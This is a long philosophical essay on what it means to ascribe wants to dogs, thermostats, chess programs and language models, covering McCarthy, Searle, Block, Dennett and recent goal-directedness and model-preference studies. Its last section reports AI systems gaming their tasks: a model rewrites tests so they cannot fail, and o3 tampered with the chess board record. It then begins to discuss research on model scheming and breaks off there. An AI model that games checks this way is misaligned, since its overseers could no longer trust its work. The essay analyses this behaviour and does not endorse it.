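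Frankfurt drew a further distinction with the example of a doctor who treats drug addicts. The doctor thinks he would understand his patients better if he felt their craving, so he wants to want the drug. But he doesn't want to take it, and he would be alarmed if the craving ever led him to. An addict who hates his addiction, by contrast, wants the drug and also wants to stay off it, and he wants the second desire to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt called this last want a second-order volition, and held that having such volitions is essential to being a person. He used "wanton" for a creature that acts on its desires without caring which of them moves it to act, and he counted all non-human animals and very young children as wantons.

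If Frankfurt was right, people's wants have a structure that dogs' wants lack. But "She wants to leave" doesn't describe this structure, since it is equally true of a woman who doesn't mind being bored and of one who is ashamed of it. The host would need to know more to predict what each will do. If he offers her coat, the first woman will take it, but the second may ask him to hide it until midnight to help her stay.

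### Could everyday psychology be false?

The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory, and probably a radically false one. He expected a mature neuroscience to displace it, as chemists displaced phlogiston when they concluded that burning things had never released any such substance. If the same happened to wants, we would conclude that nobody had ever wanted anything.

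Churchland gave three main reasons. Everyday psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, memory, mental illness, or how someone hits a moving car with a snowball. It has hardly advanced since the ancient Greeks, and it fits badly with physics, chemistry and biology, which increasingly fit with one another.

McCarthy's account offers a reply to the last reason. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he wrote that most of the analysis belief still needed would be compatible with the ancient Greek view that people think with their livers. If the husband's remark would still be true if people turned out to think with their livers, it can hardly contradict what neuroscientists find out about neurons. The theory of phlogiston, by contrast, described what happens inside a burning thing, so chemists could show that it was wrong.

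The other two reasons are weaker than they look. An approximate theory can be accurate about some matters without explaining others, just as a theory of skiing doesn't explain how snow forms. McCarthy accepted that the mental states we ascribe to people are always a highly incomplete description, and that we can't fully predict what people will do. But he thought we can often predict their malfunctions from their false beliefs, or from their stubborn pursuit of a lesser goal at the expense of a greater one. The theory is old, but it may have lasted because people use it mainly to live with one another, and it does that job well. It also isn't fixed, since the experiments with stockings and photographs have given people reason to trust their own explanations less.

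Churchland anticipated this kind of reply and answered that it could have saved alchemy. Alchemists explained the properties of metals by spirits within them. When chemists found no spirits, an alchemist could have said that "having the spirit of mercury" only ever meant being in whatever state makes a metal shine and melt. The objection is serious because a claim can imply so little about mechanism that no discovery could count against it.

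"She wants to leave" implies that she will probably take her coat if the host offers it, and that news of a cancelled train will bother her. If she refuses the coat and asks for more pudding, her husband was probably wrong. The remark also puts some limits on what can be going on inside her. If an engineer next door were moving her arms and eyes by radio, her glance at the watch would be no evidence of what she wanted. Neuroscientists could in principle discover something equally disturbing about everyone, so Churchland's conclusion is not impossible. But the failures he listed are mostly failures to explain how minds work, and the husband was only explaining why she kept looking at her watch.

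## The same reasoning applied to thermostats and other simple machines

After explaining what the sentence about the dog does and doesn't claim, McCarthy added, "We can make similar statements about machines." His next example came from the instructions for an electric blanket. According to the instructions, a control placed on a radiator would "think" the entire room was hot and leave the bed too cold. On a window sill in a cold draught, it would "think" the room was cold and overheat the bed. McCarthy thought the manufacturer could have left off the quotation marks. He admitted that most people don't need the word "think" to understand a thermostat, but he thought it probably helped some users.

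### Three beliefs and one goal

McCarthy had worked through the thermostat in detail in 1979. His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting and off when the room is a degree above it. In between, it leaves the heat as it is. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it, and the goal that the room should be OK. For a thermostat set to 20 degrees, his scheme looks like this:

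| Room temperature | Ascribed belief | What the thermostat does |
|---|---|---|
| 19 degrees or below | The room is too cold | Signals the furnace, which turns the heat on |
| Between 19 and 21 degrees | The room is OK | Nothing |
| 21 degrees or above | The room is too hot | Signals the furnace, which turns the heat off |

McCarthy ascribed nothing else to the thermostat. It has no opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on. It doesn't believe that it is a thermostat, or that it believes the room is too cold. It also doesn't need the concept of "too cold", since those words are ours. Most thermostats of the time contained a strip made of two metals, which bent as it warmed.

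He then checked the scheme against his own criteria. The beliefs come from observation and lead to action that suits the goal. He also called them consistent because they are independent of one another. That reason is odd, since a room can't be both too hot and too cold, but the beliefs are still consistent because the scheme never ascribes two of them at once. The scheme is also about as economical as it could be.

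The scheme fits less well with the principle of rationality, by which a system does what it *thinks* will achieve its goals. None of the three beliefs is about what a signal to the furnace will achieve. Suppose an electrician wires the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake. The room gets colder, the thermostat keeps signalling that the room is too cold, and the air conditioner keeps running. The thermostat is like the chicks that ran at a food cup as it moved away from them, except that a few of the chicks learned to do something else. We could add a fourth belief, that the signal warms the room, but nothing that happened to the thermostat could change that belief.

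McCarthy conceded that ascribing beliefs to thermostats is of "modest intellectual benefit", since people can understand them without it. He chose the example because a thermostat is simple enough to show clearly what ascribing beliefs involves, and partly to provoke people who thought it sloppy to talk about a machine's beliefs.

He also considered a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. It no longer controls anything, but he still wanted to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so might help somebody repair it. A technician who hears that the thermostat knows the room is cold will look for the fault further along the wire. So even for a thermostat, ascribing knowledge isn't shorthand for describing what the machine does.

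### Where the ascription does more work

McCarthy's house had thermostats that controlled the flow of hot water to each floor, and another that told the furnace when to heat the water. When it became too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither had made a mistake. A controller had tried to turn off the flow but couldn't because a valve was stuck.

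The mental words are useful here because they separate faults that need different repairs. Someone should check the thermometer if a thermostat has a false belief, and the pipes if it has a true belief but fails when it tries to act on it. McCarthy added that the system couldn't turn off the water and didn't know that it couldn't, so it couldn't tell anyone. The household coped by switching everything off until the house had cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. The system was physically able to do this itself but lacked "the knowledge or the will".

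Four years later, McCarthy imagined a much fancier climate controller. It would know what temperature and humidity each member of the family liked, detect who was in the room, and work out a compromise that took account of who had most recently had to put up with an uncomfortable room. It might also give extra weight to people of high social rank, which it would judge from how loudly everyone spoke. Someone who found the room too hot could then suspect several things:

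- The controller is trying to do the right thing but the valve is stuck, in which case it should have complained.
- It regards Grandpa as more important and is keeping the room hot in case he comes in.
- It has confused the person in the room with Grandpa.
- It has forgotten what climate this person likes.

McCarthy put the technical details in a long brochure with an appendix in small print. A child who couldn't read the appendix could still say, "Tell it Grandpa's not here now." He thought the designers would also have used mental terms when they wrote the specification. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, similarly argue that how much a recent AI system functions like an intentional actor depends on its designers' choices, such as how long it keeps memories and how far ahead it plans.

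A cash machine is simpler than the climate controller, but it too can refuse for more than one reason. McCarthy thought it might believe "There's enough money in the account" or "I don't give out that much money". A customer who thinks the machine refused because of its limit will ask for less, while one who thinks it doesn't know about this morning's deposit will come back tomorrow. In his May draft, McCarthy said the same of a shared computer that doesn't run a user's job. Perhaps it doesn't know the user wants to run, or thinks his account is out of money, or has tried and discovered that the job won't fit in its memory. The operating system's programmer might be able to translate these explanations into statements about the computer's memory, but most users could not.

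McCarthy was less sure about a billing system that sent his colleague letters of apology and then threatened to close his account. He called the system confused but thought the example doubtful because the letters arrived over several months. He thought "confused" would more obviously have been the right word if the apology and the threat had come back from the same terminal within minutes.

Dennett described a case in which even the programmer might be unable to find the want in the code. In the 1970s, he heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program for thinking "it should get its queen out early". McCarthy wrote goals as beliefs of the form "It would be good if …", so by his method this is a want. Knowing about it helps an opponent, who can expect to gain time by chasing the queen. But Dennett reported that nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early".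 The habit came from other rules working together. For example, a program that scores positions by how many squares its pieces attack may bring out its queen early because a queen attacks so many.

The chess program therefore supports McCarthy's point about the dog's nervous system without depending on anyone's ignorance of how the program works. Even if the designer had read every line of his rival's program, his remark would not have been shorthand for any of those lines.

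### Searle's objection

A useful description may still be false. Navigators can find their position by treating the stars as lights on a sphere that turns around the earth, although no such sphere exists. Someone who says that the thermostat wants the room warmer may similarly be giving a useful but false description.

The American philosopher John Searle once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. In the passage that Futility Closet's *hot air 2* (2024) quotes, McCarthy replied that it had three: that the room was too hot, that it was too cold, and that it was just right. Searle said he admired McCarthy's courage.

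In *Minds, Brains and Programs*, Searle (1980) wrote that the study of the mind starts from such facts as that people have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not. He held that any theory denying this is wrong. He asked readers to consider what it would take for a thermostat, a lump of metal on the wall, to have real beliefs, which could be strong or weak, nervous or secure. He acknowledged that he was asserting this without argument because the article had another purpose.

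Searle wanted to show that running a program is never enough to give a system states that are about anything. In McCarthy's retelling of his thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese memorises a book of rules for rearranging Chinese characters. People hand him sentences in Chinese, and by following the rules he hands back replies so good that they take him for an intelligent Chinese speaker. Searle says the man still understands no Chinese. The same example applies to wanting. If the rules led the man to hand back the Chinese for "I'd like some tea", a visitor might bring him tea, but it would be a coincidence if he wanted any.

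McCarthy replied that Searle had failed to distinguish the man, who acts as the hardware, from the process he carries out. The process might understand Chinese even though the man does not, just as a program may understand something that the computer running it does not. The man's ignorance therefore doesn't settle whether the process understands Chinese, but McCarthy's argument doesn't show that it does, and somebody who doubted that a set of rules could want tea would probably still doubt it.

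In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle later drew a distinction that applies directly to the thermostat. He compared a person who says "I am thirsty" with one who says that his lawn is thirsty because nobody has watered it for a week. The first person ascribes a real mental state, while the second speaks only *as if* the lawn were thirsty and shouldn't be taken literally. Searle held that as-if ascriptions don't describe a special kind of mental state, because the lawn has no mental states at all. He argued that if we ignored the distinction, we would have to count everything as having a mind, since even water running downhill behaves as if it were trying to reach the bottom by the easiest route.

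On Searle's view, "The dog wants to go out" and "The thermostat wants the room warmer" are very different claims, even if both help the listener. He held that causal features of the brain produce states that are about something, in animals as well as people. He thought we are right to ascribe such states to dogs, partly because we can't otherwise make sense of what dogs do and partly because dogs are made of much the same stuff as we are. He did not rule out thinking machines, but said they would need internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains.

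He left it to science to find out which powers these are, so his view is little help with unfamiliar cases. We can use it to decide what to say about a dog, which resembles us in behaviour and body, and about a thermostat, which resembles us in neither. It would be harder to apply to a robot that looked for a way out of a room as inventively as a dog does.

Searle also overstated McCarthy's commitments. Searle thought that if thermostats have beliefs, so do most of the other machines in the room. But McCarthy noted that it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car, although a car is more complicated than a thermostat. He thought the same might be true of a computer's basic hardware without its program. He also didn't claim that a thermostat's beliefs could be nervous or secure. His test was whether the ascription conveys the same information about a machine as it would about a person.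 "It thinks the room is cold" conveys, at most, what the machine or person takes the temperature to be and will probably do about it.

### A machine that looks up its answers

The American philosopher Ned Block gave a reason to doubt any test for a mind that is based only on behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation of limited length on any subject. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length in advance. Each time somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. Block thought such a machine would be no more intelligent than a toaster, and that all the intelligence in the conversation would be the programmers'.

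We could build the same machine in the shape of a dog. Its table would list everything it might see and hear in an afternoon, with a movement for each. The designers would fill in the table by asking what a dog that wanted to go out would do. The machine would scratch at the door, fetch its lead, and go to the back door if it had seen someone open it. It would be sensible for the family to say that it wanted to go out, though Block would deny that it wanted anything.

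Nobody could build either machine. Even if there were only ten sensible things to say at each turn, a hundred-turn conversation could go in 10^100 ways, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Block accepted that the machine might be physically impossible, but he needed it to be possible only in principle. He was arguing about what intelligence is, and a definition that would count the look-up machine as intelligent is wrong even if no such machine ever exists.

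The argument works against anyone who thinks that wanting something is just behaving in a certain way. It is less clearly successful against McCarthy, whose criteria also apply to how a system's internal states change. If a dog learns that the back door is locked, a single internal change affects where it goes, whom it wakes and how long it waits. In the look-up dog, the belief corresponds only to a vast number of separate entries that happen to agree. To correct the belief, an engineer would have to change them one at a time. A description in terms of beliefs and goals would fit everything the machine did but hardly anything about how it worked, and McCarthy's criteria leave open how much that should count against the description.

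In practice, the impossibility of building such a table matters more than Block allowed. No table could be large enough, so anything that responds sensibly to a great many new situations must be using a more compact method than looking up answers. A machine that could not exist therefore doesn't weaken the householder's evidence that a real dog wants to go out.

### Dennett on real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett gave his main answer to the question of whether useful ascriptions are true. He held that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a piece-by-piece list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

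He illustrated this with pictures made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each picture has black and white stripes ten dots wide, with some of the dots changed at random. Listing every dot takes 900 binary digits. If only nine dots are wrong, we can instead state the rule for the stripes and list the exceptions. Picking out one dot from 900 takes about ten binary digits, so the exceptions take about 90, and the whole description is far shorter than the full list. The stripes are really there, although the picture doesn't match them exactly. As more dots change, the difference in length shrinks, and when half of them have been changed, no stripes are left.

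Dennett thought that beliefs and wants are patterns of this kind in what people, animals and some machines do. "It wants its queen out early" is a very short description of what a chess program will do in thousands of games. It has exceptions, as the stripes do. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody could find an object's centre of gravity by taking the object apart, but engineers still make true statements about it. He contrasted centres of gravity with the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost, which exists just as much but is of no use to anyone.

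This answers the comparison with the navigators well. The stars move across the sky in a regular pattern, and would do so even if nobody sailed, although the navigators' sphere doesn't exist. Someone who says only that the stars appear to turn once a day is saying something true. Similarly, by Dennett's standard, a person who says the chess program wants its queen out is reporting a regularity that exists whether or not anyone has noticed it.

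Dennett accepted that, on this view, two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that no further fact would settle who was right about the subject's beliefs. Searle would also say that Dennett has shown only that the pattern is real, which nobody denied. The lawn follows a real pattern too, turning brown when it is dry and green again after rain, and "thirsty" describes this briefly and well.

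### Wanting and sensation

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is *trying to get*". Her example was a dog that smells meat behind a door and tries to get it by scratching around the door's edges and snuffling along the bottom. McCarthy also understood wants through what a creature does to satisfy them. But Anscombe said that only creatures with sensation can try to get things, because a creature must in some way know the thing it moves towards. She also thought that we can't describe this knowledge without mentioning what the creature wants, so we ascribe the knowledge and the want together.

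On Anscombe's view, the dog at the back door wants to go out in the full sense of the word, but a plant that bends towards a window doesn't want light, and a thermostat doesn't want anything. A thermostat can be said to sense the temperature, but "sense" can mean merely registering it, as a thermometer does, and hardly anyone thinks a thermometer feels warm.

Anscombe treated the restriction as obvious and did not argue for it at length. It fits the way most people talk, since they would probably hesitate over "The thermostat wants the room warmer" if someone asked whether they meant it. It fits less well with how they use the remark. A householder who hears it learns what will happen when he opens a window, and he would learn the same thing if the thermostat could feel the cold. But he couldn't infer that shutting the window again would be a kindness to the thermostat. If Anscombe is right,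 the sentence about the dog tells us more than the sentence about the thermostat chiefly because it supports inferences of this kind.

### Stones and lecterns

One objection to saying that a thermostat has wants is that everything else would then seem to have them too. Dennett raised this objection to his own view, using the lectern in the hall where he was speaking as an example. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern would then stay where it was, and it does. Dennett replied that we gain nothing by saying so, because we could already predict that the lectern would stay put.

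McCarthy's criterion of economy leads to the same conclusion. The lectern does nothing, so we can account for its behavior without ascribing any beliefs to it, and we should prefer that scheme to the one with two beliefs. McCarthy compared this with arithmetic. People who only ever counted single objects would not need numbers, but once they have numbers, the theory works best if it includes one and even zero. In a theory of machines' mental qualities, he likened a thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero.

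The criterion works for a stone that lies still, but it is harder to apply to a thrown stone, because we could explain the stone's fall by saying that it wants to reach the ground. An empty scheme of beliefs doesn't explain the fall, so economy doesn't clearly favour it. Gravity does explain the fall, but McCarthy's rule compares schemes of belief only with each other, not with descriptions that mention no beliefs. If we include physical descriptions in the comparison, we have to include them for the thermostat as well, and "When the temperature falls to 19, it turns on the heat" is about as short as anything we could say about what the thermostat wants.

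A mathematical result supports this worry. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) ask whether a system's behaviour is the best way to achieve some goal, given some beliefs about its surroundings. The observer may choose both the goal and the beliefs, and the beliefs need not be true. They prove that every system passes this test, though perhaps only trivially. For example, if the chosen goal is one the system will achieve whatever it does, no other behaviour could do better. Usually many combinations of goal and beliefs will fit. McGregor and colleagues count this as a strength of their approach, and they leave open whether a system needs anything more to be a true agent. But because every system passes, we learn nothing about a thing merely from being able to describe it by its goals, and we have to ask whether that description is better than the alternatives.

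### Comparing the two descriptions

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this question into a calculation. They call a system an agent if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve, and a device if we describe it by how it responds to its inputs. Every system can be described in both ways, so they use Bayes' rule to work out which description makes its behaviour more probable. If both start out equally likely, then

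P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Their judgments about familiar cases are informal. We can predict a thrown stone's path better from Newton's laws, because a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A program that plays Go well could consist of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, so "It wants to win" is a much simpler description. The thermostat is a borderline case, because describing its mechanism is about as simple as describing what it wants.

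The experiments used a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as an agent, the triangle could have the goal of reaching any one of the balloons. Described as a device, it could follow any rule that determines its next move from its last move and what is in front of it. Both descriptions allowed occasional departures from the goal or rule.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
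|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | More than 30 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed to another | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

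The slow route was better evidence of a goal than the fast one because the balloon it led to was much harder to reach, and following a simple rule would rarely have led there. The triangle that changed course counted as an agent only because the calculation allowed agents to change goals occasionally. Without that allowance, the device description fit better.

Orseau and colleagues remark that an observer might be tempted to say the triangle that turned at walls "wants to avoid walls", but that a simple rule explains it without any purpose. That is plausible, but the calculation showed only that the triangle was not heading for a balloon, because balloons were the only goals included. The odds in the table also depend on the rules and goals the researchers chose, and the researchers did not check whether people would judge the movements the same way.

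MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure that gives a degree instead of a verdict. They imagine a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. For a given goal, such as getting the cheese, they work out how agents of every level of competence would behave, and find the level that best predicts the mouse. The score is how much better this prediction is than a random guess, measured by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to what the mouse does. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the score is

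0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because running away every time is equally unlikely to be an accident, though they mention that a minus sign could distinguish the two.

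A working thermostat would do well on this measure. If the room is too cold as often as it is too hot and the thermostat always sends the right signal, it scores 0.69 for the goal of keeping the room comfortable. If someone cuts its wires, it scores 0, because a system can't score anything for a goal it has no power to affect, as MacDermott and colleagues prove. McCarthy's technician might still say that the thermostat wants the room warmer and can't do anything about it. The measure compares the goal with random guessing and not with a mechanical rule, so the high score only confirms that the thermostat's signals are no accident.

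Anything that behaves predictably would get the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues count only goals about effects on the system's surroundings, not about its own actions. They also found that the score falls as a goal becomes easier to reach. When many ways of behaving would succeed, success is weak evidence that the system was aiming at the goal.

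In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo propose a test that doesn't depend on prediction. It checks whether the changes in a system's internal state are consistent with the system having beliefs, revising them based on what it observes, and acting on them to reach a goal. This is closer to McCarthy's criteria, which also cover changes of state, and it would be a stricter test of Block's machine than any conversation could be.

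Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. Some of their objections concern odd cases, such as a stone that craves cheese. The stone can't move, so its best possible behaviour is the same as its random behaviour. They allow that MacDermott and colleagues' rule about goals a system can't affect may already cover the stone. Their more serious objection is that nobody can say which goal is being measured. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may or may not settle for cream cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a particular formal model fits the system.

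The score does depend on the model, but an observer can often choose between models by changing something. If the mouse ignores a fresh piece of cheese and keeps looking for the old one, the model in which it wants any cheese is wrong. The electric blanket is a harder case. When its control sits on a radiator in a cold bedroom, we could say that the blanket wants the bed to suit the room and, as the manufacturer puts it, "thinks" the room is hot. We could also say that it wants the bed to suit the temperature of the control itself, in which case it has made no mistake. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour wherever anyone puts the control. The second needs no false belief, but the first explains why the owner should move the control.

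## The same reasoning applied to language models

An engineer asks an AI system to repair a faulty program and gives it automatic tests that the repaired version should pass. The system leaves the fault alone and rewrites the tests so that they can't fail. "The model wants to pass the tests," she tells a colleague. He locks the test files before trying again and reads the next repair closely, in case the system has found another way around the tests.

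Her remark helps him in much the same way as a remark about a dog at the door. It means more than that the system rewrote the tests, since it might also describe a system that passed by copying the answers from a file. He also learns from it that this system is not simply bad at programming, because a bad programmer would have left the tests alone and failed them. He understands her because he has known students who wanted to pass an exam without learning the subject.

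Other things that the colleague would infer about a student, or even a dog, don't follow for the system. A student who wants to pass usually still wants to the next day, and will be pleased if she does. A dog that has been indoors for hours gets up without anyone asking it to. But *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that current AI models do nothing until somebody gives them something to respond to. He also can't assume that the system would have behaved the same way if the engineer had worded her request differently.

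A language model is a large network of simple calculations whose settings developers adjust by training. They first have it predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of human writing, and gradually change the settings to improve its predictions. They then reward answers that people rate highly or, for work such as programming, answers that pass automatic checks. After that, the settings usually stay the same. When a user types a request, called a prompt, the model calculates how likely each possible next word is. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Developers often put their own instructions before the user's, for example to tell the model that it is a helpful assistant. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, such as by running commands or sending email. One network can carry on thousands of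 separate conversations at once.

### What the model says it wants

A person's words are good evidence of what she wants, but a language model has learned from the words of millions of people who wanted things. If the engineer asks it whether it wants to pass the test, it may well say yes, but it could give that answer even if nothing in it did what a want does in a person.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model's output "I want to pass" has no literal meaning, so it isn't even false. But their argument doesn't affect the engineer's remark, because she was describing the model in her own words and could have said the same of a system that never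 produced any English.

Researchers often study what models want by repeatedly making them choose between two outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of one nationality or another. A model's choices usually fit a consistent ranking. Some rankings include preferences that the models' developers presumably never intended, such as valuing people from some countries far above people from others. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for the outcomes they said they preferred.

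The researchers worked out how seven models ranked outcomes in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and government policies. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices set aside for checking. Each model then wrote entries for imaginary writing competitions. The researchers told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. The model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. A panel of three language models, which could not see what the sponsor would fund, picked the better entry. The researchers collected 8,400 such pairs.

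They made three more comparisons with the same kinds of task. In the first, they either added an appeal for the model to do its very best or left it out. In the second, they told the model it was either "world-class" at the task or only "skilled". In the third, they either had the sponsor fund something harmful or mentioned no sponsor. The table shows how often the panel preferred the first version in each row, leaving out ties. If the difference between the prompts had no effect, the figure should be about 50%.

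| Versions compared | Essay | Grant summary | Report on a technical failure | Translation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Appeal for effort or no appeal | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

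The models wrote no better for outcomes they ranked high than for those they ranked low. They could have written better, because they did when the prompt appealed for effort.

By the principle of rationality, a model that wanted the pandas saved, and believed that a better essay would save them, should have written a better essay. Perhaps the models wanted the pandas saved but didn't believe a better essay would save them. A reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a plain-language account of the experiment, suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes in the same sort of prompt did change the models' work, and that in their written reasoning the models took the competition at face value much more often than they questioned it.

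The point about harmful outcomes is weaker than it looks, because developers train models to hold back on harmful requests, and a model might do so whether or not it believed that anyone would fund the harm. Nobody ran the experiment on people either, and they might choose pandas over cockroaches without writing any better for pandas. But the models did no better work when offered the chance to save 1,000 human lives than when offered nothing, which would be strange in a person who cared about those lives and believed the offer. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so their result may not hold for those.

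*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a closer match between what models say and what they do. The researchers asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The models gave high ratings to tasks such as explaining computer code and low ones to tasks such as counting to a billion. In separate sessions, the researchers offered each model two tasks and had it choose one and carry it out. When a model made the same choice both times, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average. Ratings also correlated modestly with the quality of the work (0.33 to 0.41).

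These ratings are therefore some guide to which task a model will pick, but they may not show what it wants. A model that reports how much it likes a task may be predicting how well it will do it, as the reply to another reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?* suggested. It may also have learned its ratings and its choices from the same writing, in which people call counting tedious and avoid doing it. On Zhou and Ackerman's evidence, a model's stated preference for an outcome is a much weaker guide to whether it will work for that outcome.

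### What does the wanting

"The dog" refers to one animal, but "the model" could refer to a network, whatever is taking part in one conversation, or a character the network portrays. Suppose the engineer's colleague gives the same network the same faulty program, and this time the network actually fixes it. Then it is unclear whether "the model" wants to pass the test or to fix the program.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has urged people to choose their words about language models carefully. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) quotes him and his colleagues, who describe the models as "role-playing" different characters. On this view, the want belongs to the character, just as the wish for revenge belongs to Hamlet and not to the actor. This explains why talk of wants helps predict what a model will do next, since anyone who knows a character well can often guess its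 next line. It also explains why the prediction may fail in another conversation, where the network may be playing someone else. Summerfield and colleagues similarly compare a model to an actor who convincingly plays a gangster. We learn little from his performance about what he wants or how he will behave when he leaves the theatre.

The comparison with an actor is less helpful when a model can act in the world. Hamlet's actions stay within the play, but a model playing a helpful assistant can send real email. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, mentions a case in which Anthropic's model Claude seemed to want to send appreciative messages to famous computer scientists. The recipients got the same messages whether the want belonged to Claude or only to a character. An actor also has his own wants after the play, such as wanting supper, and it isn't clear that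 a network has anything comparable.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman think that each conversation with a model is a separate agent, with its own beliefs and desires. Goldstein explained this in a comment to the Substack writer pauldfr, adding that he suspected much talk of role play comes from a misguided search for one set of wants that belongs to the model as a whole. The philosopher David Chalmers similarly argues, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. On either account, the engineer was dealing with an agent that wanted to pass the test and her colleague with a different agent that wanted to fix the program, so their reports don't conflict.

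But these agents have more in common than two dogs do. When Nahum and colleagues had each model rate the same tasks twice, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.88 on average. The ratings also predicted that model's choices in other sessions. So the engineer can learn something about her next conversation from this one, and could reasonably say that the network tends to produce agents that want to pass tests, much as people say terriers like to dig.

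Zhou and Ackerman's comparison of "world-class" with "skilled" shows how much a small change to the character can matter. If the network had a fixed want to write as well as it could, this change should have made little difference. Shanahan's view explains the result easily, because a world-class essayist writes better essays. But the experiment doesn't decide between his view and Goldstein and Lederman's, because they could say that the prompt created an agent with higher standards, or gave the agent a different belief about what the user expected.

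### When the wording changes the goal

Zhou and Ackerman appealed for effort by telling the model not to produce a "merely adequate" essay and to take the greatest care it could. The appeal produced a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. This is not very surprising, since people also try harder when someone tells them the work matters.

Nahum and colleagues found changes that are harder to explain by an ordinary want. They put a short sentence before a task without changing the task. If the sentence promised a $1,000 reward, the models reported more motivation and chose that task more often. If it said that effort would make no real difference, they reported less motivation and strongly avoided the task. Models that had to do a task after a discouraging sentence like this one wrote shorter and worse answers. Sentences meant to encourage them had mixed effects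 on the quality of their answers.

A person who wants $1,000 wants it for something, such as rent or a holiday, and we could check by watching how she spends it. A model has no obvious use for money, and nothing in the experiment suggested that it wanted the money for anything. It may have chosen the paid task because people usually do in the writing it learned from.

McCarthy's criteria allow a system to change its mind when it learns something new. A promise of payment is at least new information, even if it is false, but calling a model "world-class" gives it no information about what a good essay would achieve. The more such wording changes a model's apparent goal, the less accurately a single lasting goal describes its behavior.

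The engineer can check her remark, "It wants to pass the test," by varying the prompt, as an owner can check whether a dog is acting out of habit by varying the time of its walk. She could word the request in ten ways, put it in the middle of other work, or say that nobody will look at the test results. If the model rewrites the tests nearly every time, her remark is a good short description of its behavior. If it rewrites them only when the prompt says that passing is essential, a better description is that it was following the emphasis in the prompt.

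It also matters how often the behaviour occurs and what the researchers count as an instance of it. Summerfield and colleagues discuss an experiment in which models played chess against a powerful program. They accept that OpenAI's o3 often hacked the game, because it tried to rewrite the record of the board in 74% of games. But the experimenters also counted some unexpected moves as hacking because the model might have meant to confuse its opponent, though such moves could just have been bad ones.

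### Scheming and the ape-language studies

Summerfield and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute mainly examined claims that models scheme, meaning they secretly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want them to have. They compared the research behind these claims with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

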